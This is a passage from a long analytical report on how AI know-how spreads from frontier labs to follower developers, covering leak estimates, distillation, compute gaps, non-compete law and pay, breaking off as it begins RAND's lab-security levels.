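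Stronger protection for employers can also harm innovation. *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, a 2018 study of patents by Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, compared inventors across American states and found that innovation suffered where courts accepted the theory of inevitable disclosure. One possible explanation is that inventors who can't easily leave have less reason to impress other employers. The results fit this better than the explanation that fewer inventors changed jobs and combined ideas from different employers.

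The AI cases suggest that the law deters individuals more than the companies that hire them. OpenAI won against xAI, but Li lost his job offer within weeks and still had a lawsuit to defend. Researchers who have heard about this have a strong reason to leave every file behind, but much less reason to avoid using what they remember. Hiring labs also have good reason to tell recruits not to bring documents, since a single copied file could lead to a lawsuit over an otherwise lawful hire.

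The threat is even weaker across borders. In July 2026, the Justice Department agreed to dismiss a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries, and it can't bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. An American court can do much more to an engineer who wants to stay in California than to a company in Shanghai, and sanctions like those on Zhisuan matter only to companies that need American customers, suppliers or banks.

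## How much of the followers' progress comes through people

Court cases reveal a few of the secrets that people carry between companies, but not how much a follower's progress depends on them. Researchers have tried to estimate this by asking how much inside knowledge is worth, how soon rivals hear of a project, or how far copying can take a company that is short of chips.

### What an insider knows

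Buck Shlegeris estimated that a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information that comes with it, would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he will know in about 2.5 months. Lab employees he consulted gave a similar median answer, although he doesn't say how many there were.

He already hears plenty of rumours, and what he learns through conversation counts as part of his knowledge as an outsider. The 2.5 months therefore measure what has not leaked to someone with good contacts. An outsider without contacts would presumably need a larger n, and the difference between the two answers would roughly measure what conversation adds. Nobody seems to have asked such a person.

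The estimate also concerns information that helps to make AI safe. He ranks the labs' methods for training models to behave well as the most important part of this and new architectures and algorithms as the least important, while a follower would rank them the other way round. He guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't, but no single employee learns everything.

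If the 2.5-month figure did apply to techniques, a lead of that length would be useful but not decisive. The computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, so someone 2.5 months behind needs about 24% more of it.

### How soon rivals find out

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published an early study of how quickly industrial secrets leak, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a company's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. The two periods probably start at different points, since rivals could hardly learn the details before they knew the project existed.

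A rival that knows the details still has to build the product. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarizes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues looked at 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation took 70% as long as the original development and cost 65% as much. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% of the original time or more than 100%. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the inventor had know-how from related products that wasn't disclosed in any patent.

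By these standards, AI followers are very fast, releasing comparable models within months. In that time, Mansfield's firms would often still have been finding out what their rivals were doing. Information may leak much faster between AI labs than it did between manufacturers, or the followers may not need it because they are already working on the same ideas, as DeepSeek was before o1.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common lag before one American firm's science influenced another's at 3.3 years, and the lag for technology at 4.8 years. It measures influence by citations, so the lag includes the time the second firm took to do and publish its own research. A rival can therefore be using a technique daily long before it publishes anything that cites it.

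For AI there are forecasts but no comparable survey. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in the *Situational Awareness* series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He expected some of these breakthroughs to be in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning models about seven months later, so one such breakthrough was in China well within the period. But DeepSeek seems to have developed it through its own research and OpenAI's public announcement, not a leak. A forecaster who checked only whether China had the technique would therefore count the prediction as correct without evidence of a leak.

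Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, defined a thief's target as a tenth of the ten most important kilobytes that a lab produces in a month, which is less than a page of text. By his figures, a set of model weights takes up about two billion times as much space. He estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American lab had broad access to its techniques and could probably reproduce them from memory. If so, leaks would be very hard to prevent, but the estimate doesn't show how often they happen. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named insiders who leak milestones among the pressures that spread AI capabilities, but they didn't estimate how fast this happens.

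RAND warns that leaked techniques could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. This could be true for a country that is years behind. But a follower that trails by three to ten months can save little more than those months by learning how the leaders built their released models. To save more, it would have to learn techniques that the leaders haven't yet used in a public model.

### Epoch AI's argument about computing power

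The followers' main handicap is that they have much less to spend on computing. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 newsletter, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer that far behind could try to compensate by inventing better techniques, copying the leaders' techniques or training on the output of the leaders' models. If both sides become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold, so the follower narrows it only by gaining more than the leaders do.

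Epoch AI expects the leaders to have the advantage in inventing techniques, if anyone does. A shortage of chips does push a developer to economize and to try risky ideas that would be too expensive to get wrong in a large training run. But most ideas need computing power to test, and some, like the transformer, bring larger gains in larger models. The leaders can also outbid the followers for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, the laws that relate their performance to their size, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

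Epoch AI doubts that copying, which includes gossip, hiring and reconstruction from public information, can make up for a tenfold difference, partly because it takes time. Even a follower that learned every secret on the day a model came out would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also helps the leaders. They read the followers' papers, they can study open-weight models in detail, and researchers move to the richer labs as well as away from them.

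Epoch AI's other reason is an economic finding that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI concedes that the finding is not directly comparable, but thinks an effect of that size could hardly make up for the loss of nine tenths of a company's chips.

The 2% to 3% figure measures a change in what investors will pay for a company, not in how good its products are. It also reflects a small change in other firms' research, not the total benefit from all the research they have ever done. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase in their research, a much bigger change than firms normally make, the company's value would rise by 60% to 100%. Spillovers could therefore be large even if the 2% to 3% is right. The 2.3% that Li and colleagues found is a different measure, the value associated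 with a better position in the hiring network.

Training on a stronger model's output, or distillation, looks more promising for followers, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was around 10,000 tokens long, that would be at least 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much as DeepSeek used.

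But the student model has to be large enough. On the AIME maths contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A developer that distils still has to build its own reinforcement learning system if it wants a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. It concludes that computing power decides who can compete at the frontier, and that a developer with a tenth as much probably can't make up the difference.

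### Objections to the argument

Epoch AI's tenfold figure describes two small companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have much more money than either, and Moonshot AI, whose model is currently closest to the frontier, isn't in the comparison.

The size of the lag is another reason for doubt. Suppose a follower knows every technique the leaders use but has a tenth of their computing power. If the leaders' computing power quadruples each year (an assumed figure) and better techniques halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the follower's best model would match what the leaders had about 11 months earlier. Actual open-weight models trail by eight to ten months on private tests and by less on public ones, which is slightly better than this hypothetical follower would do.

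This may be partly because the gap between followers and leaders is smaller in the size of their training runs than in their budgets. Epoch AI reports that the gap in training computing has grown, but not dramatically. Distillation may explain some of the rest. Whatever the explanation, the followers don't appear to lack many techniques that would greatly improve their scores.

The three months needed for a new training run matter less than they used to, because a follower can apply a post-training technique to a base model it already has. Z.ai did this for GLM-5.3.

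Leaders and followers may copy from each other in unequal amounts. A leader can learn from an open developer by reading its papers and downloading its model, but a follower that wants a leader's secret needs a hint, a leak or its own research. If labs could stop every leak through people, the followers would lose something, while the leaders would keep most of what they learn from the followers. Epoch AI asked whether copying could close a tenfold gap. Even if it can't, it could still account for much of the followers' progress.

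### If the secrets are kept, why are followers so close?

The commenter under Buck Shlegeris's post who believed that labs leak mostly to each other was also puzzled that people said open models were not far behind, even though, as the commenter understood it, the labs had kept many trade secrets from public research. Perhaps distillation helped open models more than Shlegeris thought, the open models weren't really that good, or the secrets didn't matter much. Followers could also have rediscovered the secrets. Any of these would explain a short lag without leaks.

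Developers certainly use distillation, mostly to produce training data (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for this purpose, in over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese developers follow so quickly. She told senators that secret techniques frequently move between companies in researchers' heads, but gave no estimate of how often. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says distillation gives a new reasoning model a good start, but doesn't expect Chinese labs to suffer massively without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs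 distill* predicts that losing distillation would set the labs back temporarily. It expects the independent labs to suffer most, because companies like ByteDance have so much data of their own.

These opinions are informed but untested, since nobody has yet cut the Chinese labs off. Doing so would also be hard, because a follower may not need an account with an American lab. The best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers themselves, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

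Distillation is consistent with both parts of the puzzle, because it transfers ability without transferring the techniques that produced it. Shlegeris points out in a footnote that if open-weight models owe much of their ability to distillation, their developers are further behind in techniques than the models' scores suggest.

Some of the followers' apparent closeness comes from tuning models to the tests. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 tests that it had chosen itself. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The lag of open models roughly doubles when the test questions are private.

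A White House memorandum from April went further, arguing that models built by unauthorized distillation only appear to match the originals, and only on select tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Even on private tests, the lag is short for companies with so much less computing, so tuning to the tests explains only part of how they stay so close.

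**Secrets that matter little.** *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests how much secrets matter, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It splits the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, release date, developer and everything else. The release date stands for progress that all developers share, and the developer for whatever one company consistently does better than others.

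Differences between developers explained 14% to 18% of the variation in models' scores. For the best models, computing power explained 80% to 90% of the score. Between Llama 2 70B in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, the computing power used for training grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress in techniques was worth a factor of 7.5. Aschenbrenner expected secret breakthroughs to matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. These data don't support his prediction, although it was about the years ahead.

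Away from the frontier, which company built a model mattered a great deal. Microsoft's models matched small developers' models that used about 60 times as much computing. But Mertens and colleagues count good data and stronger teacher models as part of a company's secret sauce, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text that bigger models had written. The apparent secret technique may therefore be distillation. Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency, although their builders presumably knew much the same secrets. After allowing for release date, a model near the top of the range used its computing 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

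The study has two relevant weaknesses. It leaves out reasoning models, and therefore the most valuable secret of the period. Its frontier result also compares models that used hugely different amounts of computing power. Two labs with the same number of chips would differ mainly in data, techniques and skill, so a secret could still decide which of them leads.

**Rediscovery.** Rethink Priorities' six-month estimate for GPT-3 is the closest we have to a measured rate of rediscovery. It covers one idea, in a year when few companies were looking. Many more are looking now, but labs publish less, so a team that starts today has less to build on. Ben Cottier left staff leaks out of the GPT-3 study because they didn't seem to have played a role up to then, so we can't use the study to compare leaks with rediscovery.

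Together, these explanations could account for a short lag even if nobody leaked anything, but that isn't evidence that nobody does. Axios describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", and if the labs leak mostly to each other, open-weight models would provide little evidence of it.

### A simple model of arrival times

A model with invented numbers can show what ending leaks would achieve. Suppose a frontier lab begins to use a secret technique. A follower would take 12 months on average to rediscover it through its own research, or 6 months on average to learn it from a leak if it did no research. Assume that the two routes are independent and that each route's chance of success is the same every month.

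The two rates then add. If the rate is 1/12 per month for rediscovery and 1/6 for leaks, the combined rate is 1/4, so the technique arrives after 4 months on average. If the lab halves the leak rate to 1/12, the combined rate falls to 1/6 and the average wait rises to 6 months. If the lab stops leaks entirely, the average wait is 12 months.

If there is also another route that takes 6 months on average, such as a third company publishing the same idea, the technique arrives after 2.4 months. Ending leaks then delays it only to 4 months.

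| Routes, with the average months each would take alone | Leaks as before | Leaks halved | No leaks | Share of techniques that arrive by leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery 12, leaks 6 | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 67% |
| Rediscovery 12, leaks 6, another route 6 | 2.4 months | 3 months | 4 months | 40% |
| Rediscovery 6, leaks 12 | 4 months | 4.8 months | 6 months | 33% |

Followers in the first and third rows start with the same wait, but ending leaks adds eight months in one case and two in the other. Somebody who knew only that techniques spread within four months couldn't tell which row was right. The lag of open-weight models, however precisely measured, is therefore not enough to work out how much of the followers' progress comes through people.

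In the second row, 40% of techniques reach the follower through leaks, but without leaks the follower would have waited only 1.6 months longer. Most of the leaked techniques would soon have reached it anyway, so a lab that counted its leaks would overestimate how much they harmed it.

In practice, the routes affect each other. A hint from a friend speeds up rediscovery, so a lab that stopped such hints would also slow the follower's own research and gain more than the table shows. It would gain less if the follower responded by spending more on experiments. The rates must also differ greatly between techniques.

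The table also covers only the time until the follower has the technique, and excludes the time needed to put it into use. If that always takes three more months, ending leaks in the second row lengthens the whole process from 5.4 months to 7. This is a 30% increase, compared with 67% when counting only the time to get the technique.

### Data that would settle it

Estimating the real rates would require a list of important techniques, with the date each lab first used each one and how it learned of it. The labs' code histories contain many of the dates. Staff would have to supply the rest of the information, and might do so in confidence to a researcher whom all the labs trusted. But that researcher would have to understand the techniques well enough to recognize the same one in two labs, and would end up knowing more secrets than any employee, so the labs have good reason to refuse.

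The list would also have to include techniques that have not spread. Suppose techniques take 12 months on average to spread, and a researcher checks after a year. About 63% will have spread, taking five months on average. If the researcher counts only these, techniques will seem to spread more than twice as fast as they really do.

If leaks matter, rivals should be slower to adopt techniques from a project to which a lab restricts access than from one that it doesn't restrict. The dates of job moves could also help show whether people carry techniques between labs. If a follower tends to adopt a lab's techniques soon after hiring from that lab, and not before, the recruits probably contributed.

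Models that a lab describes but doesn't release could help measure how much distillation helps followers, since nobody outside the lab can train on their output. If followers matched these models as quickly as they match released ones, distillation could not be the main reason for their speed. Anthropic's Mythos was such a model at first, but one model isn't enough to separate the effect of withholding it from the ordinary variation in how long followers take.

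## Contracts and pay that slow departures

In the simple model of arrival times, a lab benefits from slowing leaks even if it can't stop them. Employers have several ways to make researchers leave later or arrive at a competitor with older knowledge. The limits on these methods depend mostly on where the researchers work.

### Five tools

| Tool | What the employee accepts | How it delays a technique |
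|---|---|---|
| Non-compete | No work for a competitor for a set time after leaving, typically one or two years | The recruit's knowledge is older on the first day of the new job |
| Garden leave | A long notice period on full pay, away from the office and its systems | As with a non-compete, but the employer pays for the wait |
| Non-solicitation term | No recruiting of former colleagues for a set time | The competitor gets one person instead of a team, and so only part of the know-how |
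| Confidentiality agreement | No disclosure of the employer's secrets, even after leaving | The recruit can start at once but must leave specific techniques out of the work |
| Vesting | Shares that become the employee's own in instalments over several years | Leaving early is expensive, so some people wait or stay |

A confidentiality agreement seems the fairest of these, because it restricts only the secrets. But Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements* that an employer can seldom tell whether a former employee is keeping it, while it's easy to find out where that person works. A non-compete is easier to enforce because it restricts much more. One speech recognition specialist told Marx that she had a doctorate and 20 years in the field, and her last employer had added perhaps 2% to what she knew. Its non-compete kept her from using any of her expertise, and she ended up doing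 data entry.

Non-competes and garden leave may reduce informal contact between labs, although neither stops a researcher from having dinner with a friend at another lab. Another engineer told Marx that colleagues at a strict employer would quit without saying where they were going, so he lost touch with many people in his field.

Vesting slows departures through money alone. Suppose a lab gives a researcher shares worth $8 million, which vest in equal monthly instalments over four years. After 18 months she owns $3 million and would lose the other $5 million by leaving. A rich competitor can replace that $5 million with its own shares, but a university can't. If the lab's shares have tripled in value, the competitor has to offer $15 million.

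### The law where the labs are

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) cites a finding that 58% of the S&P 1500 companies based in California have used them anyway. Two state laws that took effect in January 2024 made using them riskier. Beck Reed Riden explains that employees can now sue over a void non-compete, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers had to tell staff that their existing clauses were void.

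Most Californian employees can also resign without notice, so a lab can offer them garden leave but can't require it. Courts in the state have also struck down some non-solicitation terms. That leaves labs with confidentiality agreements, vesting and trade-secret lawsuits. Only one study has directly tested whether the ban leads Californian companies to sue more often, as many lawyers assume. The apparent link faded once the study accounted for the state's population.

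Antitrust law also bars companies from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Such an agreement would keep know-how inside a company very effectively, because it restricts even employees who never signed anything. *Who owns a scientist's mind?* (O'Reagan, 2018) recounts that Apple, Google, Pixar and other firms made such an agreement and paid an expensive settlement after the Justice Department investigated.

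Non-compete law still differs from state to state. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all non-competes, similar to California's, but a federal court in Texas set it aside in August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

In Britain, a non-compete is void unless the employer can show that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. About five million British workers have one. The government announced a three-month limit in May 2023 but never acted on it, as DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts* notes. In November 2025 the next government published five options for reform, summarized by Mondaq, which again included a three-month limit. Another option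 was to ban non-competes for people below a certain salary, which would not help AI researchers.

On 9 October 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to stop non-competes from making it harder for start-ups to hire (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). It is unclear how far the law will go. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) called it a ban, while Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* expects a restriction. Finance and consulting groups asked Burnham to reform non-competes instead of abolishing them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget gave employers little more clarity (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*), so the old test still applies.

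Even a complete ban on non-competes might change little. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to make more use of garden leave. A six-month notice period keeps a researcher out of the market for as long as a six-month non-compete. AI minister Kanishka Narayan has said the government will also look at long notice periods, according to InternetUA.

China, like Britain but unlike California, lets employers enforce non-competes. A company may impose one for up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know its secrets, but it has to pay them every month while the restriction lasts. If the contract doesn't set an amount, the courts generally award 30% of the person's former average pay. A researcher who leaves Alibaba for ByteDance may therefore have to wait up to two years, while one who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic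 can start the next day.

### Practice in London and in China

Google DeepMind is the best-known case among frontier labs. In the spring of 2025, former employees said that it was using non-competes in Britain to keep people who had worked on important projects, such as the Gemini models, from joining competitors for months. Some senior researchers had a year of paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. One former employee asked who would sign a researcher who couldn't start for a year, which is "forever in AI." Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that desperate DeepMind staff kept asking him how to get out of their contracts, and he advised people not to sign such terms. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

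The complaints have since become a political campaign. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter signed by 20 founders calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. The signatories argue that California's ban on non-competes puts British companies at a disadvantage.

DeepMind's restrictions haven't stopped people from leaving. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round, Fortune reported. Two of John Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him out of Google this summer. Fortune's figures don't separate London from California. Comparing how often DeepMind researchers leave in each place, and how soon their techniques appear elsewhere, would be unusually informative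 because they work on the same models for the same employer under different laws.

Chinese technology companies use non-competes much more widely, sometimes for quite junior staff. The online retailer Pinduoduo is notorious for this, and former employees have told Chinese media that investigators filmed them on their way into a new employer's office. In 2024, Chinese media reported that Alibaba had begun arbitration against Zhou Chang, the former technical lead of its Qwen models, for joining ByteDance in breach of a non-compete. By the following year they were describing him as one of the leaders of ByteDance's AI team, so the clause evidently did not keep him out for long.

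Non-competes also haven't kept ByteDance's own AI specialists from moving to Tencent. Perhaps ByteDance released them or Tencent covered their penalties. A non-compete does little to prevent a move if the company doesn't enforce it, or if the new employer treats the penalty as a normal cost of hiring.

### What happened when the law changed

Economists have long suspected that California's law helps explain Silicon Valley's success. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly American survey data to compare how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in the 20 largest metropolitan areas. In an average month, about 2% did. The rate in Silicon Valley was about 40% (0.8 percentage points) higher, and other computer clusters in California had similar rates. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no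 more often than other Americans.

This pattern fits the theory that the law matters, but California also differs from other states in many ways besides its law. Fallick and colleagues said they couldn't rule out an effect of local culture. A better test would use a state that changes its law while everything else stays the same.

Michigan came close to this by accident. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in March 1985 it repealed several old antitrust statutes, including the one that contained the ban. The official analysis ran to more than twenty pages and never mentioned non-competes. "We backed our way into it," a local lawyer said later. Since nobody had lobbied for the change, it is unlikely to reflect some other trend in the state's labour market.

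*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to identify when inventors changed employers. For the periods before and after Michigan's law on non-competes changed in 1985, it compared inventors there with inventors in ten states that restricted non-competes throughout. A 2008 draft covers 98,468 inventors, all of whom had patented before the change.

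Job moves in Michigan rose more slowly than in the other states, a relative drop of 8.1% according to Marx and Fleming's summary. The size of the effect depends on the method, and the draft gave a drop of 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. Non-competes most affected inventors with narrow specialities, whose skills were mainly useful to direct competitors. AI researchers who know how to train very large models are in much the same position.

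Michigan is only one state, and the change is 40 years old. More recent studies use many smaller changes, most of them court decisions that made non-competes somewhat easier or harder to enforce.

| Study | Change studied | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* | Stricter enforcement | After five years, 31% fewer inventors changed employers and companies patented 14% less |
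| Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* | Mostly stricter enforcement, 1991 to 2014 | 16% to 18% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them |
| He and Wintoki | Weaker enforcement, 1992 to 2014 | The more productive inventors moved to the more productive companies |

Reinmuth and Rockall found that patenting fell by 32% in young fields, compared with 13% in older ones. Companies also cited their own earlier patents more and other companies' patents less, as one would expect if fewer people were bringing in ideas from outside.

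Johnson and colleagues found that when enforcement of non-competes became stricter, listed companies produced fewer patents, even though they invested more in intangible assets such as research. The extra investment fits the usual defence of non-competes, which is that a company will invest more in research if its staff can't take the results to a competitor. But other losses outweighed the benefit of that investment. The missing inventions didn't simply move to other states. Johnson and colleagues estimate that patenting would have fallen by 23% if every state had tightened its rules by the average amount.

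A fall in patents could also mean that companies had begun to keep more inventions secret. This possibility matters for AI labs, which rely mostly on secrecy. But Johnson and colleagues found that patenting also fell among makers of drugs and medical devices, who patent almost everything because competitors can take their products apart. They also found that companies did not report more trade secrets than before. These findings make a real loss of innovation likely, at least in the industries that patent.

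He and Wintoki found that when people could move freely, profits rose most at companies that were already the most productive and relied on skilled staff, and the gap between them and their competitors widened. If AI is similar, California's ban on non-competes may help the leading labs more than the followers, because the leaders can hire the best people from everyone else. The ban also helps new leaders appear. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do the same kind of work, which an enforceable non-compete might have delayed by a year or more.

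### What six or twelve months are worth

The best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by about three months on public tests. A year of garden leave is four times that long, but it isn't necessarily too long, because the lag starts when a lab releases a model, and someone who leaves the lab also knows about techniques it hasn't released yet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher leaves a lab four months before it releases a model with a new technique. A competitor would match the model three months after the release, or seven months after the researcher left. If the competitor hires the researcher and can use what they know, legally or not, it needs two months to put the technique into practice.

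| Time before the researcher can start | Competitor has the technique in | Time gained by hiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 2 | 5 months |
| 3 months | Month 5 | 2 months |
| 6 months | Month 7, through its own work | None |
| 12 months | Month 7, through its own work | None |

In this example, six months of leave removes the whole advantage, and the next six months add nothing. For a technique in a newly released model, one month would be enough, because competitors would match the model in three months anyway and the recruit would need two. A full year is useful only for techniques that competitors would otherwise take a long time to find, and those are rare if competitors really are so close behind. Specific knowledge also goes out of date during the wait. After six months, the methods a leaver remembers need about 1.7 times as much computing as the newest ones.

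A long restriction also keeps the competitor from using the researcher's skill, which stays useful much longer than the secrets do. For the old employer, this may be the main benefit of the second six months of a year-long restriction. Those months are harder to justify as protection for secrets, and a British judge deciding whether a year is reasonable might ask which secrets would still be worth protecting at the end of it.

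Slowing departures probably has little effect on how fast the average technique spreads, because job moves are only one of several routes. Suppose rediscovery, conversation and job moves would each bring a technique to a follower in 12 months on average if it were the only route. With all three, the average wait would be 4 months. If stricter non-competes reduced job moves by 31%, as in Reinmuth and Rockall's data, the wait would rise to about 4.5 months. If nobody changed labs, it would be 6 months.

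These delays also have drawbacks for employers. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 10% of them a year and puts each on garden leave for six months, it is paying about 50 people not to work at any given time. If its competitors do the same, its own recruits also arrive half a year late. One of the lawyers interviewed for the study said that Michigan's employers liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" but came to realize that they had given up a "hiring sword".

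Restrictions also affect who applies. In a survey of engineers that Marx and Fleming cite, nearly 70% of those asked to sign a non-compete were asked only after accepting the job, when they had already turned down other offers. It would be hard to surprise a well-known AI researcher this way today, because they have read about DeepMind and can choose a lab in San Francisco instead. Marx and Fleming report that inventors, particularly the more productive ones, left Michigan for states without non-competes after 1985. Reinmuth and Rockall found no meaningful increase in such moves in their later data, so the risk of losing inventors may be smaller than it looks, or specific to Michigan.

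The field can lose more than the months people spend on leave. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, now a branch of AI. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, usually for less pay. None of them had been to court over it; the possibility of a lawsuit was enough to make them leave. Non-competes hurt small companies most, because they can least afford to defend a recruit. After Michigan's change, inventors who moved were considerably more likely to join a large firm.

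People who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe might welcome non-competes, because keeping researchers idle would slow the whole field. But non-competes would also slow safety research, and they would give the most protection to the companies that were ahead when the rules began.

### What pay has and has not bought

Employers in California have to rely mostly on pay to keep staff, whereas employers elsewhere can use contracts. In August 2025, as Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI promised bonuses to about 1,000 of its technical staff. The Verge reported that the largest were worth millions of dollars and that OpenAI would pay them in instalments over two years, so anyone who left early would lose the rest.

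Competition for recruits has also weakened vesting. New employees traditionally get no shares until they have stayed for a year, which discourages them from leaving before then but also from joining in the first place. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December, according to The Wall Street Journal, so that recruits would not worry about losing their job before they owned any shares.

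Very large offers have persuaded people to move. Meta used them to assemble a team within a few months that it could hardly have hired at ordinary salaries. Such offers have been much less effective at making people stay, since several of Meta's recruits soon left. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers and lost few people in 2025 relative to the number it hired, although the rapid rise in the value of its shares probably helped keep them.

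Higher pay does little to stop researchers from moving between frontier labs, partly because competitors can match it. If every lab doubles its offers, each researcher's choice between labs is the same as before, and the extra money goes from investors to researchers. Higher pay does make it harder for a university or a small start-up to hire from the labs, but moves between frontier labs are the most likely to bring a technique to someone who can use it.

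Pay also affects who joins a lab. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about new people joining Anthropic for the money instead of its mission. Someone who joined for money is presumably easier for another lab to hire away, and may take with them techniques they learned at the first.

Vesting also becomes less effective the longer employees stay and the more valuable the company becomes. The longest-serving employees often know the most about how a lab's models are made, but they also own most of their shares outright. If the company has become very valuable, they may be rich enough not to mind forfeiting the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI are both considering a stock-market listing, which would make it much easier for staff to sell their vested shares. Unless the companies keep giving experienced researchers large new grants, vesting will be least effective at keeping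 the employees who know the most.

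## Secrecy inside labs and its cost in recruiting

Some of a lab's best-informed researchers will leave, whatever it pays them. The lab can limit how much each researcher knows, what they publish, whom they meet and which devices they use. California law allows most of these rules, although it doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. But the rules also restrict everyone who stays, and some candidates may turn down a job because of them.

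### RAND's workshop

The most detailed plan for such limits comes from a study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published in July 2026. Ten experts met in San Francisco for the team's two-day workshop in 2025, and another ten took part by filling in worksheets elsewhere. The team also interviewed eight experts at length.

The experts answered yes or no to whether each route of loss would work for attackers at five levels of ability, and whether each safeguard would stop them. The team combined the answers into scores from one to five. A high score means that most of the experts thought a route would work, not that attackers often use it. Where the attackers' scores didn't match the defenders', the team tightened or loosened the safeguards for that level.

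Some routes scored highly even for an amateur with a $1,000 budget, including carelessly stored passwords, badly configured systems, tricks played on staff, and former employees. These all depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Most of the experts came from security. Three specialized in spying through people, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Such a panel can judge threats well but knows less about how much the safeguards would slow research. The experts from intelligence mostly considered expensive physical protection essential against the most capable states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that it was worth the money. Hardly anyone denied that the strictest measures would be expensive or that a lab facing such states would need them, but the experts disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

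### One question at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their security levels with an imaginary Dr. Chen, who selects training data at an AI company. Another team has a secret recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how the savings depend on the data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

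| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Chen gets her answer | Other changes to her work |
|---|---|---|---|
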